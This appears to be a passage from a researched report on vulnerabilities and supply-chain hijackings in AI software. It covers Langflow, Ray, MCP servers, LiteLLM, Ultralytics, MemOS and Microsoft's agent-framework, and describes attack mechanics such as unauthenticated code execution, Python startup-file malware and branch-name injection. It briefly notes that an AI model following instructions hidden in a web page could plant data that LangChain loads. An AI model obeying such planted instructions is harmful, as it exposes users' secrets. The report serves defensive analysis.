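| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | |

Some projects had copied the flaw from others. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, but Oligo's evidence shows only that its researchers found Meta's first. NVIDIA's developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

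Reviewers had a fair chance of catching this mistake, because the danger lies in a single named function that even a simple pattern scanner can find. Meta's fix, seven months before vLLM's, also gave them a public warning, and anyone who searched vLLM's code for the same function would have found it. vLLM has many contributors, so a shortage of people can't be the whole explanation. Developers may have noticed the function and assumed that only their own machines would connect to it. The Hacker News gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so even experts disagreed about how serious it was.

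Mature projects have made the same mistake. Django used pickle by default for session data until 2013, and NumPy's array-loading function accepted pickles by default until 2019, when NumPy was well over ten years old. But both changed their defaults before these inference servers existed, so the AI developers repeated a mistake that older Python projects had already corrected in public.

### Saved state in agent frameworks

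Tools that avoid pickle can still have this problem. LangChain saves its objects as JSON and marks them with a reserved key, `lc`, so it can rebuild them later. Until December 2025, its saving functions did not escape that key when it appeared in ordinary data. A user, or a language model following instructions hidden in a web page, could therefore supply data that LangChain would later load as one of its own objects. By default, the loader also filled in secrets from the environment, which could expose an API key.

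The researcher Yarden Porat reported this flaw on 4 December 2025. LangChain's developers released a fix in under four weeks, which is respectable by the standards of open source generally, and stopped the loader from reading secrets by default. The mistake is subtle, since the saving code and the loading code each look reasonable and the flaw appears only when someone considers them together.

LangGraph, a related framework for agents that work through many steps, had a similar problem. It saves an agent's progress in a database so the agent can resume later. VentureBeat's *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack* reports that an attacker could combine two LangGraph flaws to run code. One let the attacker interfere with database queries, and the other was an unsafe way of loading saved data. The query flaw made the saved data unsafe to trust, though a developer might reasonably have trusted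 it because the program itself had saved it.

### Langflow and the public chatbot

Langflow lets people build chatbots and agents by placing boxes on a screen and connecting them. Each box contains Python code that users can edit and the server runs. Langflow is designed to run users' code, so its security depends on whose code it accepts.

Before version 1.3.0, one of Langflow's web addresses accepted Python code for checking and ran it without requiring a login. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the flaw's publication to 7 April 2025. Four weeks later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its list of flaws that attackers have used. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login at that address.

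In HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017 Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow's Public Flow Endpoint Explained*, the researcher who found the next serious flaw describes starting with the 2025 fix and looking for other places where Langflow ran code from outside. Langflow users can make a chatbot public so that visitors can talk to it without logging in. The address that handled these visits also accepted an optional replacement for the stored chatbot. This option was meant to let logged-in users test unsaved changes, but on the public address a stranger could send a replacement containing any code, and the server would run it.

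Requiring a login would have broken every public chatbot, so the developers had to make the public address ignore replacements instead. The researcher found the flaw by comparing two functions in the same file, one for logged-in users and one for the public. Someone reviewing the whole program after the 2025 attacks could have found it the same way, which is some of the clearest evidence that an AI package lacked a review it needed.

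The developers were also inexperienced at handling security reports. The researcher reported the flaw on 25 February 2026 and had to send reminders before they replied on 10 March. They merged a fix that day but closed the advisory without publishing it. They reopened it after the researcher explained that users' tools would not alert them to the flaw without a published advisory. The maintainer in charge acknowledged that the security process was new to them. CPython, by contrast, has a security team with a routine for handling such reports.

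Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on a Langflow flaw disclosed in an advisory on 17 March. Sysdig, which sells attack detection, put vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys and saw the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory came out. Nobody had published a working exploit by then, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory's description. Over 48 hours, Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. The most persistent attackers sought passwords and keys to AI services.

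Decoys are good evidence of how soon attacks began, but not of how many real servers attackers took over. Attackers move this quickly against other kinds of software too. Sysdig cites a project that tracks more than 83,000 flaws in all kinds of software and found that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024.

Langflow's case was worse because users had no safe stable version to install. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both GitHub's advisory database and the US government's vulnerability database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested it for the security company JFrog and found that the attack still worked. The fix was due in version 1.9.0, which the developers had not yet released. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended switching to a nightly build, an automatic snapshot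 of unfinished code, because it was the only version with the fix.

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports that CISA added the Langflow flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply a fix. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates version 1.9.0, the first stable version with the repair, to 14 April, six days after the deadline.

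| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Researcher reports the flaw | 0 |
| 10 March | Developers merge a fix | 13 |
| 17 March | Advisory becomes public | 20 |
| 18 March | First attack on a decoy | 21 |
| 25 March | CISA lists the flaw | 28 |
| 26 March | Researchers show that 1.8.2 is still vulnerable | 29 |
| 14 April | Version 1.9.0 brings the fix to ordinary users | 48 |

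A study that measured the time until developers merged the fix would record 13 days for this flaw, but ordinary users waited 48 days for the release. Attackers had a description of the flaw for the last 28 of those days. The confusion over versions continued after the release, and on 17 May, a month later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no available solution.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48519*, visitors to public chatbots could still send their own code through the same address in versions before 1.9.2. Unless the two records overlap, the April fix in 1.9.0 was incomplete or a later change undid it.

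By late August, CISA had listed six Langflow flaws, and CrowdSec was seeing attackers trying to exploit another. This one let a visitor read files on the server, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 IP addresses in less than two weeks. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in version 1.7.1, released before the end of February, so the attacks could succeed only on servers that nobody had updated for about six months.

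IBM, which now develops Langflow, published four more flaws in it on 28 October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Langflow*). It rated two of them 9.8 out of 10. Attackers could use both without an account, one to run code and the other to bypass authentication (The Hacker News, 2026, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*). The affected versions ran from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The flaws may have survived every review since version 1, or IBM may have listed all versions as affected without tracing when the mistakes were introduced.

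Langflow's fame partly explains its long list of flaws, but explains less of its presence on CISA's list, which requires evidence that attackers have used a flaw. However, a Langflow server, like an AI gateway, usually holds keys to several paid services, which attracts attackers. Langflow's record is therefore strong evidence that one widely used AI package received too little review, but only weak evidence about AI packages in general.

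### Ray and the trusted network

Ray spreads Python programs across many machines, and AI companies use it to train and run models. Its job interface accepts a program over the network and runs it on those machines. By default, it did not require the sender to authenticate. Security researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023, and it was assigned CVE-2023-48022.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw. According to Ray's documentation, people should run it only inside a strictly controlled network. The job interface is also meant to run submitted programs. This argument is serious because many systems for running jobs on clusters rely on a protected network, and a login inside that network would add work for every legitimate user. Code review would not have caught the problem, because the code did what its developers intended.

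Critics replied that people often ignore such instructions. One wrong setting can make a cloud machine reachable from the internet, and if the software requires no login, an attacker can then take complete control of the machine. The dispute itself may have done harm, because operators have less reason to act on a flaw marked as disputed.

The critics' case grew stronger in 2024, when Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers used the clusters' expensive graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, among other things. Oligo described another campaign in late 2025, and Ray's developers added an optional token check at about the same time. The attacks show that the documentation was not enough protection, though they do not prove that Anyscale was wrong about who was responsible, since every victim had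 ignored the documentation.

### The package or the installation

A fault in the package affects everyone who uses the vulnerable feature, and only the developers can repair it properly. Langflow's public chatbot flaw was in the package, because users had installed the feature as intended. A fault in the installation, such as going six months without updating Langflow or connecting a Ray cluster to the open internet, affects only some users, who can correct it themselves.

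Users can change default settings, but most keep the ones the developers chose. Langflow's defaults let any visitor obtain administrator rights without a password. That suits one person trying the program on a laptop, but on a public server it lets anyone on the internet take control of the program.

Insecure defaults are much older than the AI boom. Redis, a database first released in 2009, accepted connections from any network without a password until its developers added a protected mode in 2016. MongoDB, another database from 2009, had a similar problem. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Later that year, MongoDB's developers made all new installations accept only local connections by default.

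Both databases were about seven or eight years old when these changes came, which is older than Langflow is now. Their history suggests that young server software tends to have convenient, unsafe defaults whether or not it involves AI, and that developers often change them only after large attacks. Langflow's developers had less excuse, however, because the Redis and MongoDB attacks were well known long before Langflow existed.

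MCP servers have a similar history. *Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla, explains that Anthropic designed the protocol mainly for programs on the user's own computer, where the operating system controls access. Support came later for remote servers, which have no login when set up in the usual way. Padilla recommends that the official development kits require a login unless a developer deliberately turns it off.

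### Counting exposed servers

Padilla searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the internet and checked them four times in July 2026, three days apart. Across the four scans, 640 different servers answered correctly, and Padilla tested 414 of these for flaws. Of the 414, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting access without sharing a password.

Padilla sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated", which is too strong because a server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed token. The one scan that counted servers whose tools worked without any credential found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Some of those may be harmless, since a server that looks up public documents doesn't need a login. Padilla also could not test servers that refused every request, and these are probably better protected than the rest.

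Some of the open servers were clearly dangerous. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared able to run operating system commands at anyone's request, though one server can offer many such tools. The scans that recorded the most serious cases each found 17 to 41 servers in that group. Padilla also confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand, including a document search tool that passed visitors' text straight into a database query. This is an ordinary package flaw, and requiring a login would only have reduced the number of people who could exploit it.

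In Padilla's study, 193 of the 464 MCP servers that answered on 21 July (41.6%) did not answer on 24 July. Padilla concludes from this that developers deploy MCP servers quickly and without security review.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Padilla's own list of likely reasons for the servers vanishing includes preview deployments, automated tests, restarts and laptops going offline. A preview deployment is a temporary copy of a program that developers often create so that colleagues can try a proposed change before accepting it. Some of the vanished servers may have been created for this kind of review.

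The servers that Padilla rated critical were also less likely to disappear. After three days, 9 of the 41 were gone (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). One would expect the opposite if disappearance were a sign of careless deployment. Padilla suggests that the critical servers lasted longer because people depended on them for real work, which would also be worrying.

Some of the disappearances may not be real. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464, while the list of addresses to check grew by only 13%. Thousands of MCP servers did not change that much in three days, so the scanner's success in reaching them probably varied. It waited ten seconds for a connection, and some cheap hosting services suspend idle programs and need time to restart them.

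To test the claim about review properly, a researcher could link each server to its source code, check whether anyone other than the author had approved the changes, and see whether reviewed servers last longer. Scanning small non-AI web programs on the same hosting services would also help, because many of those presumably vanish within days too.

Counts of other exposed AI systems are also easy to misread. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and traced some to working inference servers. But many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and a connection can be open without using pickle. VentureBeat reported 7,000 Langflow servers "under attack", but attackers probe almost everything they can reach, so the figure doesn't show how many servers were broken into.

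Wang and colleagues scanned AI services and found known flaws in nearly half of those they reached. Their scan is more informative about risk than one that checks only for exposure, because it also checked software versions.

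## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Langflow's flaws were mistakes by its own developers, whereas attackers published hijacked releases under LiteLLM's name in March and October 2026. LiteLLM's developers wrote candid accounts of both attacks, which readers can use to check step by step whether fast releases or too little review let the attackers in.

### Why attackers want LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that sends requests to more than 100 AI services in a single format. Companies can also run it on a server as an AI gateway, which stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, points out that an attacker who takes over that server can get the keys to every AI account behind it.

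A thief with stolen keys can run expensive models on the owner's account. The gateway also handles prompts and answers, which may contain confidential information. Between the two hijackings, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that could let attackers read and change the gateway's database. Attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

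Many people have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks, MCP servers and similar tools can install it as a transitive dependency. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Most of those downloads are probably automated, but even a short-lived malicious version can reach many machines.

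### March: a security scanner exposes the publishing token

The March attack began on 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release pipeline as a safety check. Many projects unrelated to AI also use Trivy.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, explain how the scanner got LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Their team had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the pipeline could fetch the compromised one automatically. The pipeline also kept long-lived credentials for PyPI and Docker in its environment variables. Docker distributes programs as images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Every step of the pipeline shared the same environment,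 so the scanner could read the publishing credentials even though it did not need them.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* attributes both attacks to a group calling itself TeamPCP. The Trivy compromise gave the group credentials from every project that had run the malicious program, and the group needed time to work through them. TeamPCP may therefore have attacked LiteLLM simply because LiteLLM's token was among them, though a group with many tokens would presumably start with the valuable ones.

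The group was already posting taunts about Trivy on 20 March, so LiteLLM's team had about four days to learn of the problem and replace its publishing token. That is not long for a small team, especially if nobody remembers which tools the pipeline runs.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8 the same way. Hopper (2026) noticed that day, in *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next*, that neither version had a matching release on GitHub. LiteLLM's developers later confirmed that no malicious code had entered their main code.

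Even perfect code review at LiteLLM would not have stopped the March attack. Comparing the files on PyPI with the code on GitHub would have exposed it, but installers don't do this automatically. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the GitHub code and found that all matched.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put the malware in the file that runs the gateway, so it executed only when a program loaded that file. Someone who had LiteLLM only because another package required it might never have triggered the malware.

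Version 1.82.8 removed that protection by adding a startup file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files every time it starts to find installed packages, and it runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Once 1.82.8 was installed, the malware could therefore run whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It ran from a startup file, so installing LiteLLM exposed users even if they never used it. Any Python package can include such a file, so the same attack would work through a date formatter or any other transitive dependency, including those the user has never heard of.

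### How users discovered it

The startup file also helped to expose the attack. Each Python process that the malware launched read the same file and launched another, until the processes used up the memory and crashed a user's machine. The software company CodiLime notes that people who monitored their machines' memory saw a problem before any official warning. Without the attacker's mistake of letting the processes multiply, the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

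The attackers also tried to suppress the news. When users reported the malware on GitHub, bots flooded the discussion with 88 comments, and the attackers closed it from a maintainer's account.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. PyPI gives the total as 2 hours and 32 minutes, one minute more than the sum, presumably because of rounding. Thirteen users sent reports, which sped up the response.

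Other accounts give very different exposure windows. Xygeni puts the window at about five and a half hours, but it counted until PyPI deleted the files at around 16:00, well after the quarantine had blocked new installations. LiteLLM's developers wrote that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but according to PyPI's timeline, nobody had reported the malware within that time. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because its staff handled both the reports and the quarantine.

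The March compromise didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image. The developers built that image from pinned dependencies, and it didn't use the malicious files from PyPI.

### The reforms after March

LiteLLM's developers stopped publishing new versions until 30 March, when they released 1.83.0 through a rebuilt pipeline. Tests, security scans and publishing now ran in separate environments, so a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. The developers also adopted Trusted Publishing, which removed the long-lived PyPI token that the attackers had used. The security company Penligent says the changes also included signed Docker images and release tags that could not be moved to a different image.

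The LiteLLM team replaced their keys, deleted about 6,000 open branches from their code repository, and began pinning the tools in the pipeline. They brought in Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to investigate the attack, and Veria Labs to audit the gateway. The audit and reports from independent researchers led to several fixes, including one for a critical flaw that let attackers bypass authentication if the operator had turned on an optional login method. The team started a bug bounty in April, and by late August LiteLLM had a director of security.

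LiteLLM probably had more outside scrutiny after March than most PyPI packages get. Most of the reforms were sensible, and they closed the route that TeamPCP had taken. Veria Labs examined the gateway and the release process, but the October attackers got in through an experimental tool that LiteLLM opened to the public in May.

### October: a leaked key and an official release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the main source for the October compromise. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security and Wang is one of its engineers. Their account replaced several updates that the company posted during the investigation, some of which turned out to be wrong.

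On 27 May, someone committed a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. The file contained the master key to a server running the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code changes and submitted them as pull requests. The team soon noticed and overwrote the commit. Overwriting a commit removes the file from the visible history, but GitHub may still show the old commit to anyone who has its address. The team also listed the exposed keys it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

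The agent platform needed a GitHub token to submit pull requests. It held an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, and does not ask its holder to authenticate again before sensitive actions. A careful setup would have used a separate account that could do little other than submit pull requests.

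On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then added code to branches of internal repositories to extract secrets from LiteLLM's automated systems, and obtained two engineers' tokens this way. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI services.

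The attacker next tried to make the release system build LiteLLM from a malicious repository instead of the real one. The release system's repository had strict rules requiring changes to be reviewed and approved. These rules blocked the change until the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off and pushed it.

At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The signature was valid and Trusted Publishing offered no protection, because the files came from the right pipeline.

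The malware again ran from Python startup files (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*; Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this time the malware also took AI provider keys from the gateway's database.

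The release went out at 4:40 a.m. California time. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC and had it blocked on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to that registry.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | A compromised security scanner | A master key in a public repository |
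| How the attackers published | Direct upload to PyPI with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Matching release on GitHub | None | The pipeline built from a malicious repository |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |

Docker users were worse off in October because the attackers targeted the pipeline that built their images. The malicious image had four tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`. LiteLLM's developers had planned to stop publishing `main-stable` on 1 September, but it was still in use seven weeks later. A cautious user could easily have chosen that tag because its name included "stable" and received the malware.

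On the evening of the attack, LiteLLM's developers wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to the later account, the owner's token overrode the repository rules and also led the attacker to the engineers' tokens, so the controls seem much less independent than the developers first described.

### Did the pace of releases help the attackers?

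LiteLLM normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account works only from a physical device in the company's office, so someone who stole tokens over the internet couldn't use it.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The developers temporarily wanted to release more often and to copy bug fixes into older versions. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

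This is the most direct evidence from either attack that release speed weakened security. But Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule anyway. They believe the attacker used the engineers' identities to avoid leaving suspicious entries in the audit log, GitHub's record of administrative changes.

Their qualification is convincing, because the attacker had already used the owner's token to disable the protections on the release repository. Removing the office-device rule as well would have created another log entry, which might have alerted someone, but the earlier change doesn't seem to have alerted anyone in time. The relaxed rule made the attack easier and harder to notice, but LiteLLM would probably have lost control of its releases even if the rule had not been relaxed.

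The timing could suggest that the rule mattered more. The attacker had held the owner's token since 10 October but published nothing until Wednesday 21 October, the same week that LiteLLM relaxed the rule. The weaker rule had therefore been in force for about three days at most. The attacker may have noticed the change and taken advantage of it. Equally, the attacker may have spent those eleven days collecting other keys, which would have been harder once a malicious release had drawn attention.

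Frequent releases may also make a malicious one harder to notice. CodiLime argues that an unexpected release should itself be a warning sign, but LiteLLM's developers publish so often that one more version hardly stands out. Stable versions normally came out on Saturdays at the time, so a new one on a Wednesday morning was unusual. However, few users would have known the schedule, and urgent fixes could appear on any day.

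The developers also published many nightly builds that, according to LiteLLM's *Release Cycle*, had passed automated tests but had "no manual review". Stable versions get much more testing, including a week of use by early users and two rounds of manual checks. The attacker avoided this whole process by giving the malicious package a stable version number.

An earlier reliability fault, which involved no attacker, is a better example of haste in LiteLLM's ordinary work. In August, the developers merged a one-line change that could make the gateway use more and more memory when requests kept failing. They merged a fix on 3 September but left it out of version 1.100.0, which they declared stable two days later. One customer's servers then crashed dozens of times. The developers acknowledged that a ticket filed three days before the release had correctly identified a problem in the same code.

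### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM's team immediately removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and started replacing all tokens for its internal systems. On 30 October, the company published an article about why the reforms after March had failed to prevent the new attack.

From 2 November, the developers moved weekly releases from Saturday to Tuesday and set Monday aside for testing. More people are likely to be at work on a Tuesday if something goes wrong. LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) also announced the long-term-support line as a one-month trial.

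Neither change slowed LiteLLM down, because the company still brings out a new stable version every week.

From 15 November, the pipeline also signed releases without a stored signing key. This gives attackers one less secret to steal, but it would not have helped in October, when the official pipeline signed the malware.

The company also opened a private registry in November. Organisations with access get fixes for the most severe flaws before LiteLLM publishes the details. The developers justify this by saying that attackers can now use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before most users have upgraded. The concern is reasonable, since attackers needed only 36 hours in April, but users without access to the registry stay vulnerable for longer.

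Trail of Bits then reviewed LiteLLM's code through a programme it runs with OpenAI, proposed fixes, and sorted through reports from independent researchers. LiteLLM announced in late November that it would release the fixes over the next three to four weeks. The review deals with accidental flaws in the package, so it complements the changes to tokens and approvals.

### What was special about an AI project

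Keys to AI services are the clearest connection between the compromises and AI. The October attacker looked mainly for these keys inside LiteLLM's own systems. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists AI provider keys among what the malware stole from users. The same malware took cloud credentials and developers' secrets, which thieves sought long before AI gateways existed.

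AI also explains why the owner's token was on the agent platform. An agent that submits code changes needs some access to GitHub, and companies are now building many such agents. Older tools such as Dependabot also need access to submit pull requests, and a limited account would have been enough for the agent. The mistake was giving an experimental system the most powerful token in the organisation.

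LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source* lists an article about a background agent that merged pull requests "with no human in the loop". LiteLLM published that article on 27 May, the day the master key leaked. The agent's merging is some of the best evidence that an important AI package accepted unreviewed changes, but it doesn't explain the attacks, because neither hijacking involved malicious code that an agent had merged.

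The pressure to release quickly comes partly from the AI industry. A gateway is more useful if it supports a new model on the day the model comes out, and LiteLLM's blog had 12 posts announcing "day 0" support in September. Developers of numerical libraries rarely face such deadlines. However, LiteLLM can add some models by updating a list, without a new release, and the temporary push in October was for more frequent releases and bug fixes in general. AI competition is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the relaxed rule.

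The remaining mistakes could have happened in any project. Developers of all kinds of software accidentally publish keys, forget to revoke them, and fail to pin the tools in their pipelines. Trivy's compromise also exposed projects outside AI, including telnyx.

In both attacks, code review mattered less than control of credentials. A second person could have prevented the October attack by checking that someone had revoked the master key, or by asking why the agent platform had an owner's token. Counting approved pull requests would not measure this kind of scrutiny. Long-established projects may be better at such checks because they have written procedures and more people to follow them, but two attacks on one company can't show whether they are.

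### What nobody knows about the victims

Nobody has published a reliable count of victims for either attack. PyPI counted downloads in March, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and some copies never run. Download counts also don't measure harm, since a single installation may have exposed a company's most important keys, while hundreds of downloads in test systems may have exposed nothing valuable.

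The security magazine Assured (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found signs that the March attackers had done more than steal secrets. It is unclear how many organisations this affected. Stolen keys can keep working for months if their owners don't replace them, so some of the damage may not be visible yet.

Even less is known about the October compromise. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology, noted at the end of that month that nobody knew how many systems had installed version 1.107.0. Neely added that the exposure window was reported by LiteLLM itself, and that the detailed malware analysis came from a company that sells protection against such attacks. LiteLLM's developers had good reason to report times accurately because their users needed them, but their figure of 40 minutes in March was wrong according to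 PyPI's timeline.

Some victims may not know they had the package. Those who do know cannot simply upgrade, because pip, Python's usual installer, is itself a Python program, and starting it could run the malware again. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, and then replace every secret accessible from the machine.

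## Other malicious AI packages, and the same attacks on mature software

LiteLLM's attackers had to gain the right to publish under its name. Other attackers instead registered a name that an installer would choose by mistake, or made up a package that looked like a company's official product. The check that failed was the project's control over its releases in the first case, the installer's choice of source in the second, and the user's judgement about who made the package in the third.

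### A command hidden in a branch name

Ultralytics develops YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. On 4 December 2024, an attacker got the project's build process to publish a version of its Python package that contained a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses other people's computers to earn digital money.

The attacker opened a pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account can do. Ultralytics ran an automated workflow on every pull request, and the workflow copied the name of the submitter's branch into a command. The attacker had chosen a branch name that was itself a command, so GitHub's machine ran it. The workflow had the project's own permissions even though a stranger had triggered it, and the attacker used those permissions to tamper with the build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. When the pipeline next built a release, it used the altered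 files and published the miner in version 8.3.41.

That version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The developers released 8.3.42, intended as a clean replacement, but it came from the same poisoned process and also contained the miner. It stayed up for about an hour. Larson, a security developer who works on PyPI, explained that the attacker had then obtained the project's PyPI API token. Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed on 7 December. Ultralytics had already adopted Trusted Publishing, but nobody had revoked the old token.

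The miner mainly used victims' computing power, though the attacker could just as easily have stolen their passwords. Among the hijackings of AI packages, this one is the strongest evidence for the critics. A researcher had reported the same kind of injection flaw in Ultralytics' workflows in August 2024, and the developers fixed it but later reintroduced it. A careful review of the later change by a second person could well have prevented the attack.

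### MemOS and its publishing tokens

MemTensor's MemOS gives AI agents a memory that lasts across conversations. On 23 September 2026, malicious versions of two of its packages appeared, one on npm and one on PyPI. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the attacker pushed changes to MemTensor's repositories that stole the publishing tokens used by the release workflows. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) reports that the attacker did this through a maintainer's GitHub account. A rule requiring a second person to approve workflow changes might have stopped this, if it covered every branch and the attacker couldn't switch it off.

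The npm package connects MemOS to OpenClaw, the popular AI agent. In the malicious versions, the malware ran when the agent started and each time the agent searched its memory, which also gave the malware the text of the user's prompt. npm's decision to skip installation scripts by default would not have helped, because the attacker had put the malware in code that the plugin runs during normal use.

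The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. PyPI quarantined its package the same day, but the npm versions were still available when The Hacker News published its article. That article drew on a report that the security company Socket posted at 09:16, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), so the npm versions had been up for more than three hours. The malware could use the tokens it stole to copy itself into other packages, but three days later 林 reported that nobody had seen it spread. There is no reliable count of victims.

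A month later, attackers put another self-copying program into version 0.5.144 of an npm package from the AI company Tensorlake, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

### Microsoft's agent-framework

MemTensor is a small company and may have lacked the staff to prevent the attack. Microsoft does not have that limitation, but attackers hijacked its agent-framework package too, so a large sponsor does not always prevent these attacks.

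Microsoft confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) that someone uploaded versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 to PyPI without authorisation on 17 November, and that both stole credentials. The malicious code was in the published packages but not in the repository. Taylor did not explain how the attacker gained access.

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, found no GitHub release matching version 1.26.1. Genuine releases include both the source code and a ready-to-install file, and are published alongside a core package with the same version number. Version 1.26.1 had only the ready-to-install file and still required version 1.26.0 of the core package. The attacker therefore probably built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as in the March attack on LiteLLM.

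According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:20. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* adds that the first version was already gone when the attacker uploaded the second, so its removal did not stop the attacker from publishing again.

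Both versions used a Python startup file, so they ran even in programs that never used agent-framework. They collected any OpenAI keys and Hugging Face tokens they found, but concentrated on credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The harm was probably limited, partly because the malware sent what it found to a free web service that records at most 100 requests per address. Read confirmed that the service had captured no more than 50. This roughly fits the package's popularity. At 41,000 downloads a week, it would average about 180 in 45 minutes, many of them by automated systems that requested an older version. The malware ran each time Python started, so one machine could account for several of the 50 requests. Even so, a single request could contain the keys to a company's entire cloud account.

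Earlier in the year, on 19 May, an attacker published three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package, which runs long jobs and has no particular connection with AI. StepSecurity reported that all three appeared within 35 minutes and that the package had more than 400,000 downloads a month. According to Corgea, the attacker uploaded them with a stolen API token. Microsoft had six months' warning that attackers were after its publishing access, although nobody has shown that the two attacks exploited the same weakness.

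Large sponsors don't prevent hijackings, but they may make them rarer. Microsoft publishes hundreds of packages, so two hijackings in a year could be a low rate. It responded cautiously, closing the framework's repository and telling people to stay on version 1.26.0 until further notice, which also leaves them without fixes for ordinary flaws. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was still no date for reopening the repository.

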